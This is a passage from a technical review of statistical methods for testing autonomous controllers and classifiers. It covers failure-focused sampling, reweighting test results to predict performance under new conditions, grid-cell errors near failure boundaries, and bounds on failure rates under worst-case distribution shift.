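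In a third experiment, the learned controller RT-1x had to pick up a drinks can in simulation, and each method had 70 tests and three seeds. Each test was recorded only as a success or failure, so near misses could not guide the search. Without its exploration step, the coverage-aware method did about as well as random sampling, because it depended on whichever failures the first ten random tests had happened to find.

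However, covering a wider range of failures can reduce the share of tests that find one. On a fourth task, involving errors in a car's perception, Parashar and colleagues removed the exploration and the clustering. The share of tests that found at least a moderate failure rose from 24% to 32%. But the failures were closer together, as the coverage score fell from 0.78 to 0.48, and the share of severe failures fell from 3% to 1%. If testers judge a method by how many failures it finds, they will tend to choose one that keeps finding the same failure.

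### Drawing only failures

Testers who want to know what typical failures look like can restrict the original distribution to scenarios that fail. Lipkis and Agogino (2023), in *Discovery and Analysis of Rare High-Impact Failure Modes Using Adversarial RL-Informed Sampling*, write this distribution as

q(x) = p(x) × f(x) / P(failure)

Here p(x) is the probability of scenario x in the original conditions, and f(x) is 1 if the controller fails in it and 0 otherwise. Dividing by the overall failure rate makes the probabilities add up to 1.

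For the toy controller in Palo Alto, 0.95% of all runs are failures on dry roads and 1% are failures on wet roads, so the distribution of failures is 49% dry and 51% wet. Wet roads are twenty times as dangerous, but dry roads are nineteen times as common. An engineer who fixed only the wet-road problem would therefore remove about half of the failures. A test that concentrated on the most dangerous roads would hide how many failures happen on dry ones.

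For O'Brien's robot, a tester could approximate this distribution by drawing at random from the roughly 9,650 failed runs. About 57% of the draws would be harmful failures and 43% task failures. An engineer could use them to see which failures to work on and how common each kind is. Replaying them on the same controller would reveal little, since nearly all would fail again.

This method needs a collection of failures, which random testing of a good controller rarely produces. Testers therefore search for failures, but many searches keep returning the same one. Adaptive stress testing, which NASA researchers and others have used on aircraft systems, trains a program to find the most probable sequence of disturbances that leads to failure. Lipkis and Agogino point out that with enough training, its best results all become minor variations of one another. *Diffusion-Based Failure Sampling for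 Evaluating Safety-Critical Autonomous Systems* (2024) reports the same problem with search methods and instead trains a diffusion model, the type of network behind many image generators, to produce different kinds of failures. *Model-based Validation as Probabilistic Inference* (2023) treats the task as Bayesian inference and draws many failures from the distribution instead of looking for a single worst case.

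Sinha and colleagues measured how much a narrow search can miss by comparing BAMS with the cross-entropy method, which repeatedly moves its test distribution towards the worst results so far. The cross-entropy method moved towards dangerous scenarios but settled on only some of the failure regions. When each method then drew a sample equal to 5% of the recorded stretches, BAMS found 51% of the failures and the cross-entropy method found 9.6%. Random sampling found 4.8%.

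A distribution made up of failures may contain scenarios that no controller could handle, such as a pedestrian who steps out one metre ahead of a fast car. *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles, Part I* (2026) leaves out all cases in which a collision is unavoidable. Excluding these cases makes sense for comparing controllers or guiding repairs, but it would be a mistake when estimating how often people get hurt, since unavoidable collisions also cause injuries.

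### Keeping some ordinary scenarios

All of these designs rely on the failures testers already know about. Lipkis and Agogino warn that if testers build their expectations into the tests, they may never discover the failures they did not expect, which may be the ones that matter most. They suggest drawing part of the test from the original distribution and the rest from a copy of it shifted towards a known failure:

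q(x) = ε × p(x) + (1 − ε) × p_shifted(x)

If ε is 0.2, about 200 of 1,000 runs are ordinary scenarios. That gives a 95% chance of hitting any failure region that makes up at least 1.5% of the original conditions, even if the map shows nothing there. The test could still miss smaller regions. The ordinary share also limits the importance weights to 1/ε, because no scenario can be more than 1/ε times as probable in the original conditions as in the test. With ε at 0.2, no weight exceeds 5, so a single unusual run cannot dominate an estimate of the real failure rate.

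Testers have to be careful when combining several known failures. Suppose an aircraft misses the runway if gusts push it steadily to the left or steadily to the right. If testers choose a direction separately for each gust, the pushes mostly cancel out and the aircraft lands safely. Lipkis and Agogino therefore choose one failure at random at the start of a run and use it throughout.

Moss, Kochenderfer and colleagues (2023), in *Bayesian Safety Validation for Failure Probability Estimation of Black-Box Systems*, compared several of these choices on a mathematical test problem with two separate square failure regions, one less likely to occur in operation than the other. Exploration tests sampled where their statistical model was most uncertain, boundary tests where it put the probability of failure near 50%, and failure tests where it predicted failure. Every combination of these test types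 had 90 tests, repeated with five seeds.

| Tests spent on | Share of tests that failed | Error in the estimated failure rate | Share of the space classified correctly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exploration | 4.4% | 4.4% | 98.0% |
| Boundary | 41.1% | 93.7% | 96.0% |
| Failures | 70.7% | 21.7% | 96.0% |
| Exploration and boundary | 18.9% | 18.5% | 98.0% |
| Boundary and failures | 43.6% | 24.8% | 96.5% |
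| Exploration and failures | 31.8% | 10.1% | 97.6% |
| All three | 29.8% | 3.6% | 97.8% |

Boundary tests alone gave by far the worst estimate. Moss and colleagues explain that without exploration, these tests concentrate on one failure region and neglect the other. The 96.0% for boundary tests in the last column is also poor, because a model that called the whole space safe would be about 95% correct. Evenly spread tests on this problem failed only about 5% of the time.

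The full mixture had the smallest error, but exploration alone came close, and Moss and colleagues do not report how much the results varied between seeds. The mixture's clearer advantage is that it found about 27 failures in 90 tests, while exploration found about four, and it estimated the failure rate at least as well. A mixture is the safest choice described here for testers who need both failures to study and a reliable picture of the whole space. Boundary tests are most useful once exploration has located the failure regions, and tests deep inside a region are useful when severity matters.

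### What a score means under a designed distribution

Kim's robot arm, tested at the company AgentAI with the same controller throughout, succeeded in 33.3% of the broad tests, 63.9% of those in the boundary band, and 48.6% of the two sets combined.

The rise came mainly from leaving out the worst conditions, such as the heaviest objects, though Kim reads it as confirmation that the method found the transition zone between success and failure. A band centred on the boundary should produce about as many failures as successes, so a success rate of 63.9% suggests that this band lay more on the success side. Kim also reports that the focused tests covered 31.1% of the transition zone, less than the roughly 40% expected from an even spread over the narrowed ranges.

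Every focused test also had at least one obstacle, while some broad tests had none, and Kim reserved 30% of the focused tests for heavy, slippery objects. The extra runs slightly improved a model that predicts failures. Given one failed and one successful run, it ranked the failed run as riskier 78.0% of the time, up from 75.4%. But the improved model had learned from twice as many runs, so the choice of scenarios may not explain the whole gain.

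Designed tests can also make a system look far worse than it is. Moss and colleagues tested a neural network that detects runways from an aircraft's camera. It failed in 57.2% of 999 designed tests, but they estimated its failure rate in operation at 0.58%. In slides on their work, Lipkis and Agogino report that they could force a near-collision in 97% of simulated encounters with a collision-avoidance system for small drones. That figure measures how effective their search was at causing near-collisions. It would be alarming only if nearby drones actually behaved as the search made them behave.

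*Beyond Infraction Scores* (Bulat, Ardelean and Kirby, 2026) shows that the mix of scenarios in a designed test can change how controllers rank, even when they all face the same scenarios. Seven driving controllers faced a gap between two parked cars in simulation, with three runs at each of twelve gap widths. Eight gaps were wide enough to drive through. The other four were too narrow, so the right response there was to stop. The usual driving score multiplies the share of the route completed by a penalty for collisions and other violations.

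| | Wide gaps | Narrow gaps | All gaps | Behaviour at the narrow gaps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SimLingo | 75.5 | 52.2 | 67.8 | Hit the cars in all 12 runs |
| TF++ | 78.1 | 40.6 | 65.6 | Stopped in all 12 runs |

TF++ did better where it could pass and stopped where it couldn't, yet SimLingo has the higher overall score. SimLingo loses points for pushing past the parked cars but earns more by completing the route. A third of the gaps in the test were too narrow. If fewer than about 18% had been, TF++ would have come first, so making the test harder favoured the controller that caused harm.

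The test still needs narrow gaps, because without them a controller that never stops could score well. Bulat and colleagues count clean passes through wide gaps and stops at narrow ones separately, and each makes up half of the final score. Adding more narrow gaps no longer changes the balance. The result still depends on which widths the testers choose, since a gap that is barely wide enough is much harder to judge than one with a metre to spare.

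## Predicting performance in the new conditions, and why prediction is worst near failures

Testers can often predict the controller's performance in new conditions without running it again. O'Brien and colleagues did this by reweighting, which means averaging the old test results, with each result weighted by its scenario's probability under the new conditions. Such predictions are reliable in parts of the scenario space where the controller always succeeds or always fails. They are least reliable near the failure boundary, where many failure-focused tests are concentrated.

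### How reweighting works

The broad test of the robot gave O'Brien and colleagues a failure rate for each of their 1,000 cells. To predict the failure rate in new conditions, testers also need the probability that a scenario from those conditions falls in each cell. They multiply each cell's new probability by its observed failure rate and add up the results:

predicted failure rate = Σ p_new(cell) × f_observed(cell)

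This is the sum from the toy example, with cells in place of wet and dry roads. Testers can use the same sum to predict success, task failure and harmful failure separately.

Condition 2, which draws goals evenly between 30 and 50 inches, is simple enough to work out by hand. The cells are 5 inches tall, so this range covers exactly 400 of them. In the original tests each cell had a probability of 1 in 1,000, and in condition 2 each of the 400 has a probability of 1 in 400. All the harmful failures lay in these cells, so each one now counts 2.5 times as much:

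predicted harmful failure rate = 5.47% / 0.4 ≈ 13.7%

In condition 1, where no goal is above 30 inches, the predicted harmful failure rate is zero. About 60,000 of the original runs had goals in that range and none ended in harm, so testers can be 95% confident that the true rate is below 0.005%. O'Brien and colleagues show their predictions only as bars in a chart. The 13.7% and the other worked figures for the robot are independent calculations based on the conditions and test results in their paper.

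The method needs at least one test in every cell that the new conditions can reach. The early J-turn trials all started from the same initial state, so reweighting them could not have predicted the results in other weather or from other starting states. Chandra Shekar and colleagues similarly warn that a validation cannot detect such failures if it reuses the training conditions.

Waymo uses the same formula to compare its robotaxis with human drivers. In *Dynamic Benchmarks*, Chen, Scanlon and colleagues (2024) estimated how often people would crash if they drove where Waymo's cars drive. They divided three American counties into map cells of about 1.27 square kilometres and calculated the human crash rate in each. They weighted each cell's rate by the cell's share of the 21.9 million miles that Waymo's cars had driven without a human behind the wheel. In San Francisco the weighted crash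 rates were 10% to 47% higher than the unweighted ones, depending on the severity of the crash, because Waymo's cars drove more in cells where people crash often. A higher human crash rate makes Waymo's record look better, so the comparison depends heavily on whether the weighting is right.

### Two errors, both in mixed cells

A cell's observed failure rate can be wrong for the new conditions in two ways. The new conditions may favour a different part of the cell, with more or fewer failures than the part where most of the old tests fell. This is the within-cell error. The observed rate is also an estimate from a limited number of runs, which adds sampling noise. For one cell, the true contribution to the failure rate minus the predicted one is

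error = p_new × (f_new − f_test) + p_new × (f_test − f_observed)

Here f_test is the cell's true failure rate when its scenarios follow the testing conditions, and f_new is the true rate when they follow the new conditions. The first term is the within-cell error and the second is the sampling noise.

If the controller succeeds in every scenario in the cell, all three rates are 0. If it always fails, all three are 1. Either way both terms vanish, however strangely the new conditions arrange their scenarios inside the cell and however few tests it contains. All the error therefore comes from mixed cells. Two failure rates can differ by at most 1, so

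total error ≤ Σ p_new(cell), summed over the mixed cells

Statisticians have used the same property to study sampling on a grid. *Adaptive stratified sampling for non-smooth problems* (2021) bounds the variance of an estimate using only the cells that contain the jump from one outcome to the other.

An error can come close to this limit. Suppose the robot fails at every obstacle speed up to 0.80 inches per second and succeeds at every higher speed. Uniform tests in cells that cover speeds from 0 to 1 then give an 80% failure rate. If the new conditions contained only speeds between 0.85 and 0.95, the robot would never fail, but reweighting would still predict an 80% failure rate.

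By contrast, performance is easy to predict well inside a failure region. If every obstacle moved at 0.3 inches per second and the failure region filled the cells at that speed, testers would correctly predict failure every time. Prediction is harder near the boundary, and nearly all the tests in a band around it fall in mixed cells, which contain both successes and failures.

At most 370 of the robot's 1,000 cells contained observed failures. The table shows how much probability each condition puts in those cells, and whether that condition changes how scenarios are distributed inside them.

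| | Probability in cells that may be mixed | Distribution inside a cell |
|---|---|---|
| Original tests | 37% | Uniform |
| Condition 1 | 10% | Still uniform |
| Condition 2 | 77.5% | Still uniform |
| Condition 3 | 79% | Changed for speed |
| Condition 4 | 58% | Changed for speed and goal |

The limit for condition 2 is 77.5 percentage points, but its within-cell error is zero because the cut at 30 inches falls exactly on the edge of a layer of cells, and scenarios remain evenly spread inside every cell above it. The only remaining error is sampling noise. The prediction uses about 40,000 runs, and O'Brien and colleagues checked it with 100,000 new ones. For a harmful failure rate near 13.7%, predicted and observed rates should then differ by less than about 0.4 percentage points in 95% of repetitions.

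Testers can identify mixed cells only from test results. A cell with 100 successful runs may still contain a small pocket of failures, which the calculated limit on the error excludes unless a test has fallen inside it. If the new conditions are concentrated in that pocket, the error can exceed the limit.

Waymo's map cells have the same weakness. A square kilometre of city can contain both a busy junction and quiet side streets. If Waymo's cars use the busy roads more than other drivers do, the cell's average crash rate will be too low for the comparison.

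### A mixed cell worked through

In conditions 3 and 4, the obstacle's speed follows a bell curve, with negative values set to zero. We again assume that the robot fails whenever the obstacle's speed is 0.80 or less. The real robot failed without harm in only about half of such scenarios, but the assumption is probably more accurate in condition 3, where every goal lies beyond the obstacle's path.

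Under these conditions, 15.9% of all scenarios fall between 0 and 1 inch per second, and 13.6% fall at 0.80 or below. Uniform tests gave this slice of the space a failure rate of 80%, so the prediction is

0.80 × 15.9% ≈ 12.7%

The true figure is 13.6%, about 0.9 points higher than predicted. This is because 42% of the scenarios in this slice have obstacles that never move, and all of those scenarios lie in the slice's failing part.

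If O'Brien and colleagues had redrawn the negative speeds instead of setting them to zero, reweighting would have predicted too many failures instead of too few. The slice would contain 9.8% of scenarios, and 7.4% of scenarios would fall in its failing part, but reweighting would predict 7.9%. The curve rises towards its mean, so within the slice it gives slightly more weight to the faster obstacles, which the robot handles.

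Sampling noise is much smaller. The slice has 100 cells with about 100 tests each. With a failure rate of 80%, the standard error of one cell's observed rate is √(0.8 × 0.2 / 100), or 4 percentage points. Averaging over 100 equally weighted cells divides this by 10, to 0.4 points. The slice makes up only 15.9% of the new conditions, so the standard error of the prediction is about 0.06 points. In condition 3, only 40 of these cells have any weight, which raises the prediction's standard error to 0.10 points.

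Running four times as many uniform tests would halve the noise from 0.06 to 0.03 points but would not reduce the 0.9-point error, because the observed rate would still converge to 80%. Using narrower cells works much better. The next table shows the effect of dividing the speed range more finely while keeping the divisions of the other two variables and the total of 100,000 tests the same.

| Width of a cell in speed | Tests per cell | Predicted failures | Within-cell error | Sampling noise (standard error) |
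|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 inch per second | 100 | 12.7% | 0.87 points too low | 0.06 points |
| 0.5 | 50 | 13.7% | 0.18 points too high | 0.04 points |
| 0.25 | 25 | 13.6% | 0.03 points too high | 0.02 points |

Narrower cells also reduce the noise, even though each cell has fewer tests. Only mixed cells contribute noise, and narrower cells leave less of the space in them. Testers don't have to run new tests, because a cell is only a way of grouping results they already have.

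### The cost of finer cells

O'Brien and colleagues also expect finer cells to give better predictions, but dividing all three ranges more finely soon leaves many cells untested. With 50 divisions per range, there are 125,000 cells for 100,000 tests. If the tests fall at random, about 56,000 cells, or 45% of the space, will have none. O'Brien's thesis recommends assuming the worst outcome in untested cells to keep predictions conservative. Here that would give a predicted failure rate of about 50% in the original conditions, where the robot failed in less than 10% of runs. With 100,000 tests, each range can have at most about 20 divisions if every cell is to have at least one run.

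Finer cells also reduce the mixed share of the space slowly. He and Zhu (2017), in *Asymptotic Normality of Extensible Grid Sampling*, use a result that applies to any boundary with a finite surface area. If n equal cells divide a space with d variables, the number of cells that the boundary crosses grows at most in proportion to

n^(1 − 1/d)

The share of mixed cells is therefore inversely proportional to the number of divisions per range. In the robot's three-variable space, a flat boundary crosses about 100 of 1,000 cells (10%) with 10 divisions per range, and about 400 of 8,000 (5%) with 20. Halving the share takes eight times as many cells with three variables and 64 times as many with six.

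Sensor noise sets another limit, because random errors in the robot's inputs turn its failure boundary into a band where the same scenario can succeed or fail. Every cell that touches this band is mixed. With 50 divisions, a cell is only two standard deviations of the noise wide in both speed and goal, so a band that extends two standard deviations on either side of the boundary is already about two cells wide. Making the cells even smaller would hardly reduce the mixed share. It could still reduce the within-cell error, because the probability of failure changes gradually across the band and is nearly constant inside a very small cell. But a single run shows only success or failure, so testers need repeated runs to measure the probability of failure there.

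Waymo chose large cells for a different reason. Chen and colleagues write that smaller cells would be better in theory, but police reports often give imprecise crash locations and the mileage data lack detail on minor roads. If cells were very small, a crash on one street could be counted in the next street's cell.

### Refining only near the boundary

Cells with a single outcome cause no error, so they don't need to be divided further. Testers could cut only the robot's 100 slowest cells into four slices each. This would give 1,300 cells in total and still leave about 25 tests in each new slice. *Sequential design of computer experiments* (2010) treats estimating a failure probability and locating a failure boundary as closely related tasks, because both require knowing precisely how the system behaves near the boundary.

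Gerasimov and Vořechovský (2023), in *Failure Probability Estimation and Detection of Failure Surfaces via Adaptive Sequential Decomposition*, build their cells by connecting tested scenarios into triangles, or the equivalent shapes in more dimensions. If the tests at all corners of a cell succeeded, they count its whole interior as safe, and if all failed, they count it as failing. Cells with both outcomes are mixed, and the area outside all the cells is unexplored. The algorithm then picks the test expected to settle the outcome for the most probability. That test either splits a mixed cell or extends the explored area.

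At any stage of testing, testers can read off a range for the failure rate. If the classification is right, the rate is at least the probability of the failing shapes, and at most that plus the probability of the mixed shapes and the unexplored area. The method uses only whether each test succeeded or failed, so it works even when outcomes change abruptly. Gerasimov and Vořechovský recommend it for no more than eight variables. They also warn that it can miss a small failure region that lies entirely inside a shape whose corners all succeeded, which would make the upper end of the range too low.

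Testers who know both distributions exactly can avoid within-cell error by giving each run its own importance weight instead of grouping runs into cells. For the robot in condition 3, a run at a speed of 0.9 would get a slightly larger weight than one at 0.1. This doesn't work for the 6.7% of scenarios in which the obstacle stands still, because uniform tests practically never draw a speed of exactly zero. Testers would have to run extra tests with a stationary obstacle and weight those separately.

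Weighting single runs becomes harder with more variables, because the weights grow erratic and a few test cases dominate the estimate. *Mandoline* (Chen, Goel and colleagues, 2021) describes this problem and gives an example with two variables, one of which has no effect on performance. The irrelevant variable is always positive in testing and always negative in use. No test case could occur in use, so every weight is zero, and so is the estimate. Weighting only on the variable that affects performance solves the problem.

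Their method therefore uses groups again. Users define the groups with simple yes-or-no rules for how they expect conditions to change, such as whether a sentence contains "not", and the method weights test cases by these rules alone. On language and image classification tasks, it cut the estimation error by a factor of up to three compared with standard weighting when the rules captured the whole shift, and up to two when they didn't. Chen and colleagues split the remaining error into a part that depends on how well the groups capture the shift and a part that depends on the amount of data, much as one can for the robot.

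The choice of variables raises the same trade-off as the width of the cells. O'Brien's thesis studies this trade-off for a neural network that detects pedestrians in photographs, where using too few variables puts easy and hard images in the same cell and using too many leaves many cells without tests. O'Brien repeatedly split the test set at random, estimated failure rates from one part and checked the predictions on the other. The expected error was lowest with three variables: the brightness of the image, whether the pedestrian is in the road, and the type of scene.

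### Cells with few tests

Sampling noise was small for the robot because every cell had about 100 runs and none of the four conditions gave any cell more than about five times its original probability. It can become the larger error when new conditions put a lot of weight on cells with few runs. Failure-focused conditions make rare scenarios common, so they often do this if the original tests followed ordinary use.

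Bishop and Povyakalo (2016), in *Deriving a frequentist conservative confidence bound for probability of failure per demand*, calculated how much confidence testers lose in such cases. They had in mind systems such as the software that shuts down a nuclear reactor, which engineers correct and retest from scratch if it fails a single test. After N tests without a failure, testers can be 95% confident that the failure rate is below about 3/N. This assumes that each kind of demand is as common in use as in the tests. If it isn't, the limit rises to roughly

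(3/N) × largest value of p_new/p_test

where p_new and p_test are the probabilities of a kind of demand in use and in the tests. The formula assumes the worst case, in which any failures that the tests missed belong to the kind of demand with the highest ratio.

In their example, a system passes 3,000 tests spread over five kinds of demand, but only six tests cover the rarest kind. The 95% upper limit on its failure rate is 0.1%. If the rarest kind then grows from 0.2% to 10.2% of all demands, it becomes 51 times as common, and the formula raises the limit to 5.1%, as if the system had passed only 59 tests. An exact calculation gives 4.0%. Adding 300 tests of the rarest kind, a 10% increase in the total, lowers the limit to 0.22%.

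The same reasoning applies to cells with no observed failures. If all six runs in a cell succeed, testers can conclude with 95% confidence only that its true failure rate is below about 39%. They should therefore add runs to a thinly tested cell before relying on it.

### Predicted and observed results

To check their predictions, O'Brien and colleagues ran the robot in 100,000 new scenarios under each of the four conditions. They compared the predicted and observed rates of success, task failure and harmful failure in each condition. All twelve predictions were within 2 percentage points of the observed rates. The predictions were less accurate for the conditions with normal distributions than for those with uniform ones.

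Within-cell error would explain that difference, because scenarios are spread evenly inside each cell in conditions 1 and 2 but not in conditions 3 and 4. The slow obstacles alone could account for an error of about 0.9 points. Condition 4 also changes the distribution of goals, which adds little error in the layer of cells from 35 to 40 inches. Even if every goal of 38.47 inches or more ended in a collision, the prediction for that layer would be only about 0.3 points too high. The top layer is harder to judge, because 42% of its goals are exactly 50 inches. If the robot collides more often when the goal is 50 inches than when it is 46, the prediction for harmful failures will be too low, but the published results don't give the collision rate for either goal.

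O'Brien and colleagues call condition 4 the most challenging to predict when they explain how they designed the conditions. Their text doesn't report the error for each condition, so it doesn't establish that condition 4 had the largest one. Condition 3 puts more probability in cells that may be mixed, while condition 4 changes the distribution inside the cells along two variables instead of one.

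An error of 2 points also matters more when the predicted rate is low. It makes little difference to a success rate of 90%, but it would be about a seventh of the predicted 13.7% harmful failure rate. In condition 1, where the predicted rate is zero, it would mean that the robot hit the obstacle in one run out of 50. The original tests practically rule that out, so a single figure for all twelve comparisons understates how accurate some of the predictions must have been. O'Brien and colleagues left confidence intervals for each prediction to future work.

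The robot was a favourable case because its three variables were known and its probabilities were exact. The pedestrian detector in O'Brien's thesis worked on real photographs, which no short list of variables describes completely. O'Brien predicted the share of pedestrians that the network would detect at different times of day and in groups of different sizes. The predictions were off by 0.5 to 2 percentage points for pedestrians outside the road and by 2 to 5 points for those in the road, whom a car is most likely to hit. For two image collections from other sources, the errors reached 10 points.

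Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2021) show in *Assessing the Reliability of Deep Learning Classifiers Through Robustness Evaluation* that a plain average can understate a classifier's error rate when ordinary use concentrates near the boundary between classes. One of their networks sorts points in a square into two classes. They divided the square into 62,500 cells and estimated the network's error rate in each. A plain average over the cells gave 0.30%. Weighting the cells by how often points fall in them raised it to 0.49%, because both the points and the mistakes were most common near the boundary. On a second set of points, spread almost evenly over the square, weighting made little difference (0.80% against 0.83%).

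Zhao and colleagues assumed that the network was always wrong in cells containing points from both classes. Testers of a controller can likewise count every cell with both successes and failures as a certain failure. The predicted failure rate can then be too low only if there are hidden pockets of failure or errors in the probabilities for the new conditions.

Zhao and colleagues also calculated an upper confidence limit of 0.4899% for the first network, barely above the estimate of 0.4891%. But the network had misclassified 1.8% of the points in an ordinary test, and the estimate should roughly match that figure if those points represent normal use, as the method assumes. The limit mainly reflects sampling noise, and at least two other errors may explain the gap. First, Zhao and colleagues estimated how often points fall in each cell with a smoothing method that spreads each point's weight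 over at least a fifth of the square's width, which moves some of the weight away from the border. Second, for cells with no labelled points, they treated the network's most frequent answer as correct. As they acknowledge, this is a strong assumption if the network has regions where it does worse than guessing. In a cell where it is wrong 90% of the time, the method would record an error rate of 10%.

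## Calculating the worst distribution shift of a given size

To reweight old results, an assessor must know how often each kind of scenario will occur in the new conditions. An assessor who doesn't know this can ask how high the failure rate could rise if the mix of scenarios changed. If any change is allowed, the answer is 100% for every controller that can fail, because the new distribution could put all its weight on one failing scenario. This is true whether the controller failed once in 100,000 tests or in half of them, so the assessor has to limit the size of the shift and justify the limit.

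One can limit the shift by requiring the new conditions to resemble a group that makes up some minimum share of the tests, capping a statistical measure of the difference between distributions, or letting only certain physical quantities change. These limits give very different results for the same tests of O'Brien's robot.

### A minimum share of the tests

Suppose the new conditions must match some part of the original tests that makes up at least a share a of them. No scenario can then become more than 1/a times as common as before. If every scenario always ends the same way, the worst group takes in as many failing scenarios as it can hold and fills any remaining room with successes. If p is the failure rate in the tests,

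worst failure rate = the smaller of 1 and p / a

For the robot's harmful failures, p is 5.47%.

| Minimum share a | Largest increase in a scenario's probability | Worst harmful failure rate |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (no shift) | None | 5.47% |
| 0.4 | 2.5 times | 13.7% |
| 0.1 | 10 times | 54.7% |
| Below 0.0547 | More than 18 times | 100% |

Condition 2 keeps 40% of the tests and every harmful failure, so its predicted rate of 13.7% is the highest possible for a group of its size.

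The formula overstates the worst-case failure rate when outcomes are partly random. In Palo Alto, the toy controller failed in 1.95% of runs, and 5% of the roads were wet. For a share of 5%, the formula gives a failure rate of 39%. But the most dangerous 5% of driving is all the driving on wet roads, where the controller fails 20% of the time, and a change in the weather can't select only the wet runs that end in failure. The most dangerous 10% is half wet and half dry, with an overall failure rate of 10.5%. Testers should average the outcomes for each kind of scenario first, then look for the group with the highest average failure rates.

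Letting only some variables shift has a similar effect. About 23.7% of the robot's runs with goals of 38.47 inches or more ended in harm. If harm were equally common at all of those goals, changing the goals alone could not raise the rate above 23.7%, because the obstacle's speed and start time would still vary as before. The formula gives 54.7% for a share of 10% because it lets all three variables shift together.

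### The robustness certificate

A minimum share can be hard to choose. Li, Namkoong and Xia (2024), in *Evaluating Model Performance Under Worst-case Subpopulations*, let the assessor set the highest acceptable loss instead. They then look for the smallest share at which the worst group's loss stays within that limit, and call this share a certificate of robustness. A smaller share is better because the guarantee then covers smaller groups.

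If a harmful failure rate of 10% were acceptable for the robot, the certificate would be 5.47 / 10, or 54.7%. Every group that makes up at least that share of the tests has a failure rate of 10% or less, but some smaller groups exceed it. If only 5% were acceptable, there would be no certificate, because the robot already exceeds that rate in the original tests. For the toy controller in Palo Alto, a limit of 10% gives a certificate of about 10.6% when only the weather can shift.

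With many variables, testers can't average the outcomes for each kind of scenario directly, because most kinds occur only once or never. The method of Li and colleagues estimates the loss of the worst group as follows:

1. Split the test cases into several parts and set one aside.
2. On the other parts, train a model to predict the loss from the variables that define the groups. Find the cut-off that the highest share a of its predictions exceed.
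3. In the part set aside, average the highest share a of the predicted losses.
4. Among the cases above the cut-off, measure how far the actual losses differ from the predictions on average, and add this difference to the result.
5. Repeat with each part set aside in turn, and average the results.

After the correction in step 4, the estimate is close to the actual average loss of a group that the model selected without using that group's results. If the model can't identify the dangerous cases, the group it selects will be less dangerous than the true worst one, and the estimate will be too low.

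Their main experiment compared four image classifiers that sort satellite photographs into 62 types of land use. All four were about 60% accurate on 11,483 validation images taken up to 2013. The researchers measured loss by cross-entropy, which penalises confident mistakes heavily, and defined groups by information such as location and cloud cover. They then checked the classifiers on 22,108 images from 2016 to 2018.

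| | Average loss, up to 2013 | Average loss, 2016–2018 | Accuracy, 2016–2018 | Loss in Africa, 2016–2018 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP WiSE-FT | 2.78 | 2.84 | 56% | 3.08 |
| DenseNet ERM | 2.78 | 3.50 | 53% | 5.41 |
| DenseNet IRM | 2.44 | 2.94 | 51% | 4.46 |
| DPN-68 | 2.75 | 3.55 | 53% | 5.61 |

An assessor choosing by average loss on the older images would have picked DenseNet IRM. The worst-group estimates favoured CLIP WiSE-FT, by a larger margin for smaller groups, and CLIP WiSE-FT did best on the later images. It beat DenseNet IRM only slightly in average loss, but by a wide margin in Africa. This is encouraging, but it is only one comparison of four models, and Li and colleagues included the CLIP model because earlier work had already found it robust.

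They also show one way to justify a minimum share. For a model that predicts doses of the blood thinner warfarin, they wanted good performance for patients of every race aged 50 or over. The smallest of these groups made up 5% of the data, so they suggest a share of 5%. Across the four models they compared, the worst group of that size had a loss up to six times the average loss.

### A limit on Kullback–Leibler divergence

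Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence measures how much one distribution differs from another:

divergence = Σ p_new(x) × ln(p_new(x) / p_test(x))

The sum runs over all scenarios x. It is zero if the two distributions are the same, and it grows as the new conditions concentrate on scenarios that were rare in the tests.

To find the worst case, suppose the new conditions have a harmful failure rate of r, and every scenario always ends the same way. The divergence then splits into parts:

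divergence = r × ln(r/p) + (1 − r) × ln((1 − r)/(1 − p)) + r × D_harm + (1 − r) × D_other

D_harm is the divergence between the new and old distributions when both include only the harmful scenarios, and D_other is the corresponding divergence for all other scenarios. Neither can be negative, and both are zero if the relative frequencies within each group stay the same. The smallest shift that reaches the rate r therefore multiplies the probability of every harmful scenario by r/p and that of every other scenario by (1 − r)/(1 − p). The assessor raises r until the first two terms add up to the limit.

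| Limit on divergence | Worst harmful failure rate | Change in each harmful scenario's probability |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 9.0% | 1.6 times |
| 0.1 | 18.2% | 3.3 times |
| 0.916 | 54.4% | 9.9 times |
| 2.91 or more | 100% | 18.3 times |

Statisticians call this an exponential tilt and write it as

p_new(x) ∝ p_test(x) × e^(λ × f(x))

Here f(x) is 1 for a harmful scenario and 0 otherwise, and a larger λ means a larger shift. *Minimax Optimal Estimation of Stability Under Distribution Shift* (Namkoong, Ma and Glynn, 2022) uses the same formula for harms that vary in severity, such as collisions at different speeds. The tilt then shifts probability towards the most severe scenarios.

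*Robust Stochastic Outperformance under Kullback-Leibler Ambiguity* (2025) suggests drawing stress scenarios from a tilted distribution, with the limit setting how severe they are. For the robot, a tester using a limit of 0.1 would replace about 13% of the ordinary scenarios with random draws from the harmful failures.

Condition 2 has a divergence of ln 2.5, or 0.916, because it makes every goal it keeps 2.5 times as likely. It produces 13.7% harm, while the worst shift of the same size produces 54.4%. The smallest shift that produces 13.7% harm has a divergence of 0.047. The other 95% of Condition 2's divergence comes from shifting probability among harmless scenarios, mainly by leaving out the short goals.

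Other ranges of goals show how much the direction of a shift matters:

| Goals | Divergence from the original tests | Harmful failure rate |
|---|---|---|
| 0–30 inches (condition 1) | 0.51 | 0% |
| 10–30 inches | 0.916 | 0% |
| 30–50 inches (condition 2) | 0.916 | 13.7% |

A large shift can thus make the robot safer, while a divergence of just 0.1 can more than triple its harmful failure rate. *The s-value* (2021), a paper on the stability of statistical findings, likewise notes that its measure of a shift's overall size doesn't show which kind of shift causes the damage.

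Condition 2 is the worst case for a minimum share of 0.4 but a mild one for a divergence limit of 0.916. The minimum share prevents any single scenario from becoming more than 2.5 times as common. The divergence limit applies to an average, so it lets harmful scenarios become almost ten times as common. *What's in a ball?* (2015) warns that a worst-case analysis is valid only if its measure of distance has a convincing justification.

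Assessors also have to choose the size of the limit, which is one of the biggest difficulties according to Namkoong and colleagues. Namkoong and colleagues instead start from the worst acceptable performance and calculate the smallest divergence that would cross it. For the robot, a divergence of 0.016 is enough to reach 10% harm, and 0.79 is enough to reach 50%. An acceptable failure rate is easier to discuss than a divergence, but someone still has to judge whether a divergence of 0.016 is likely.

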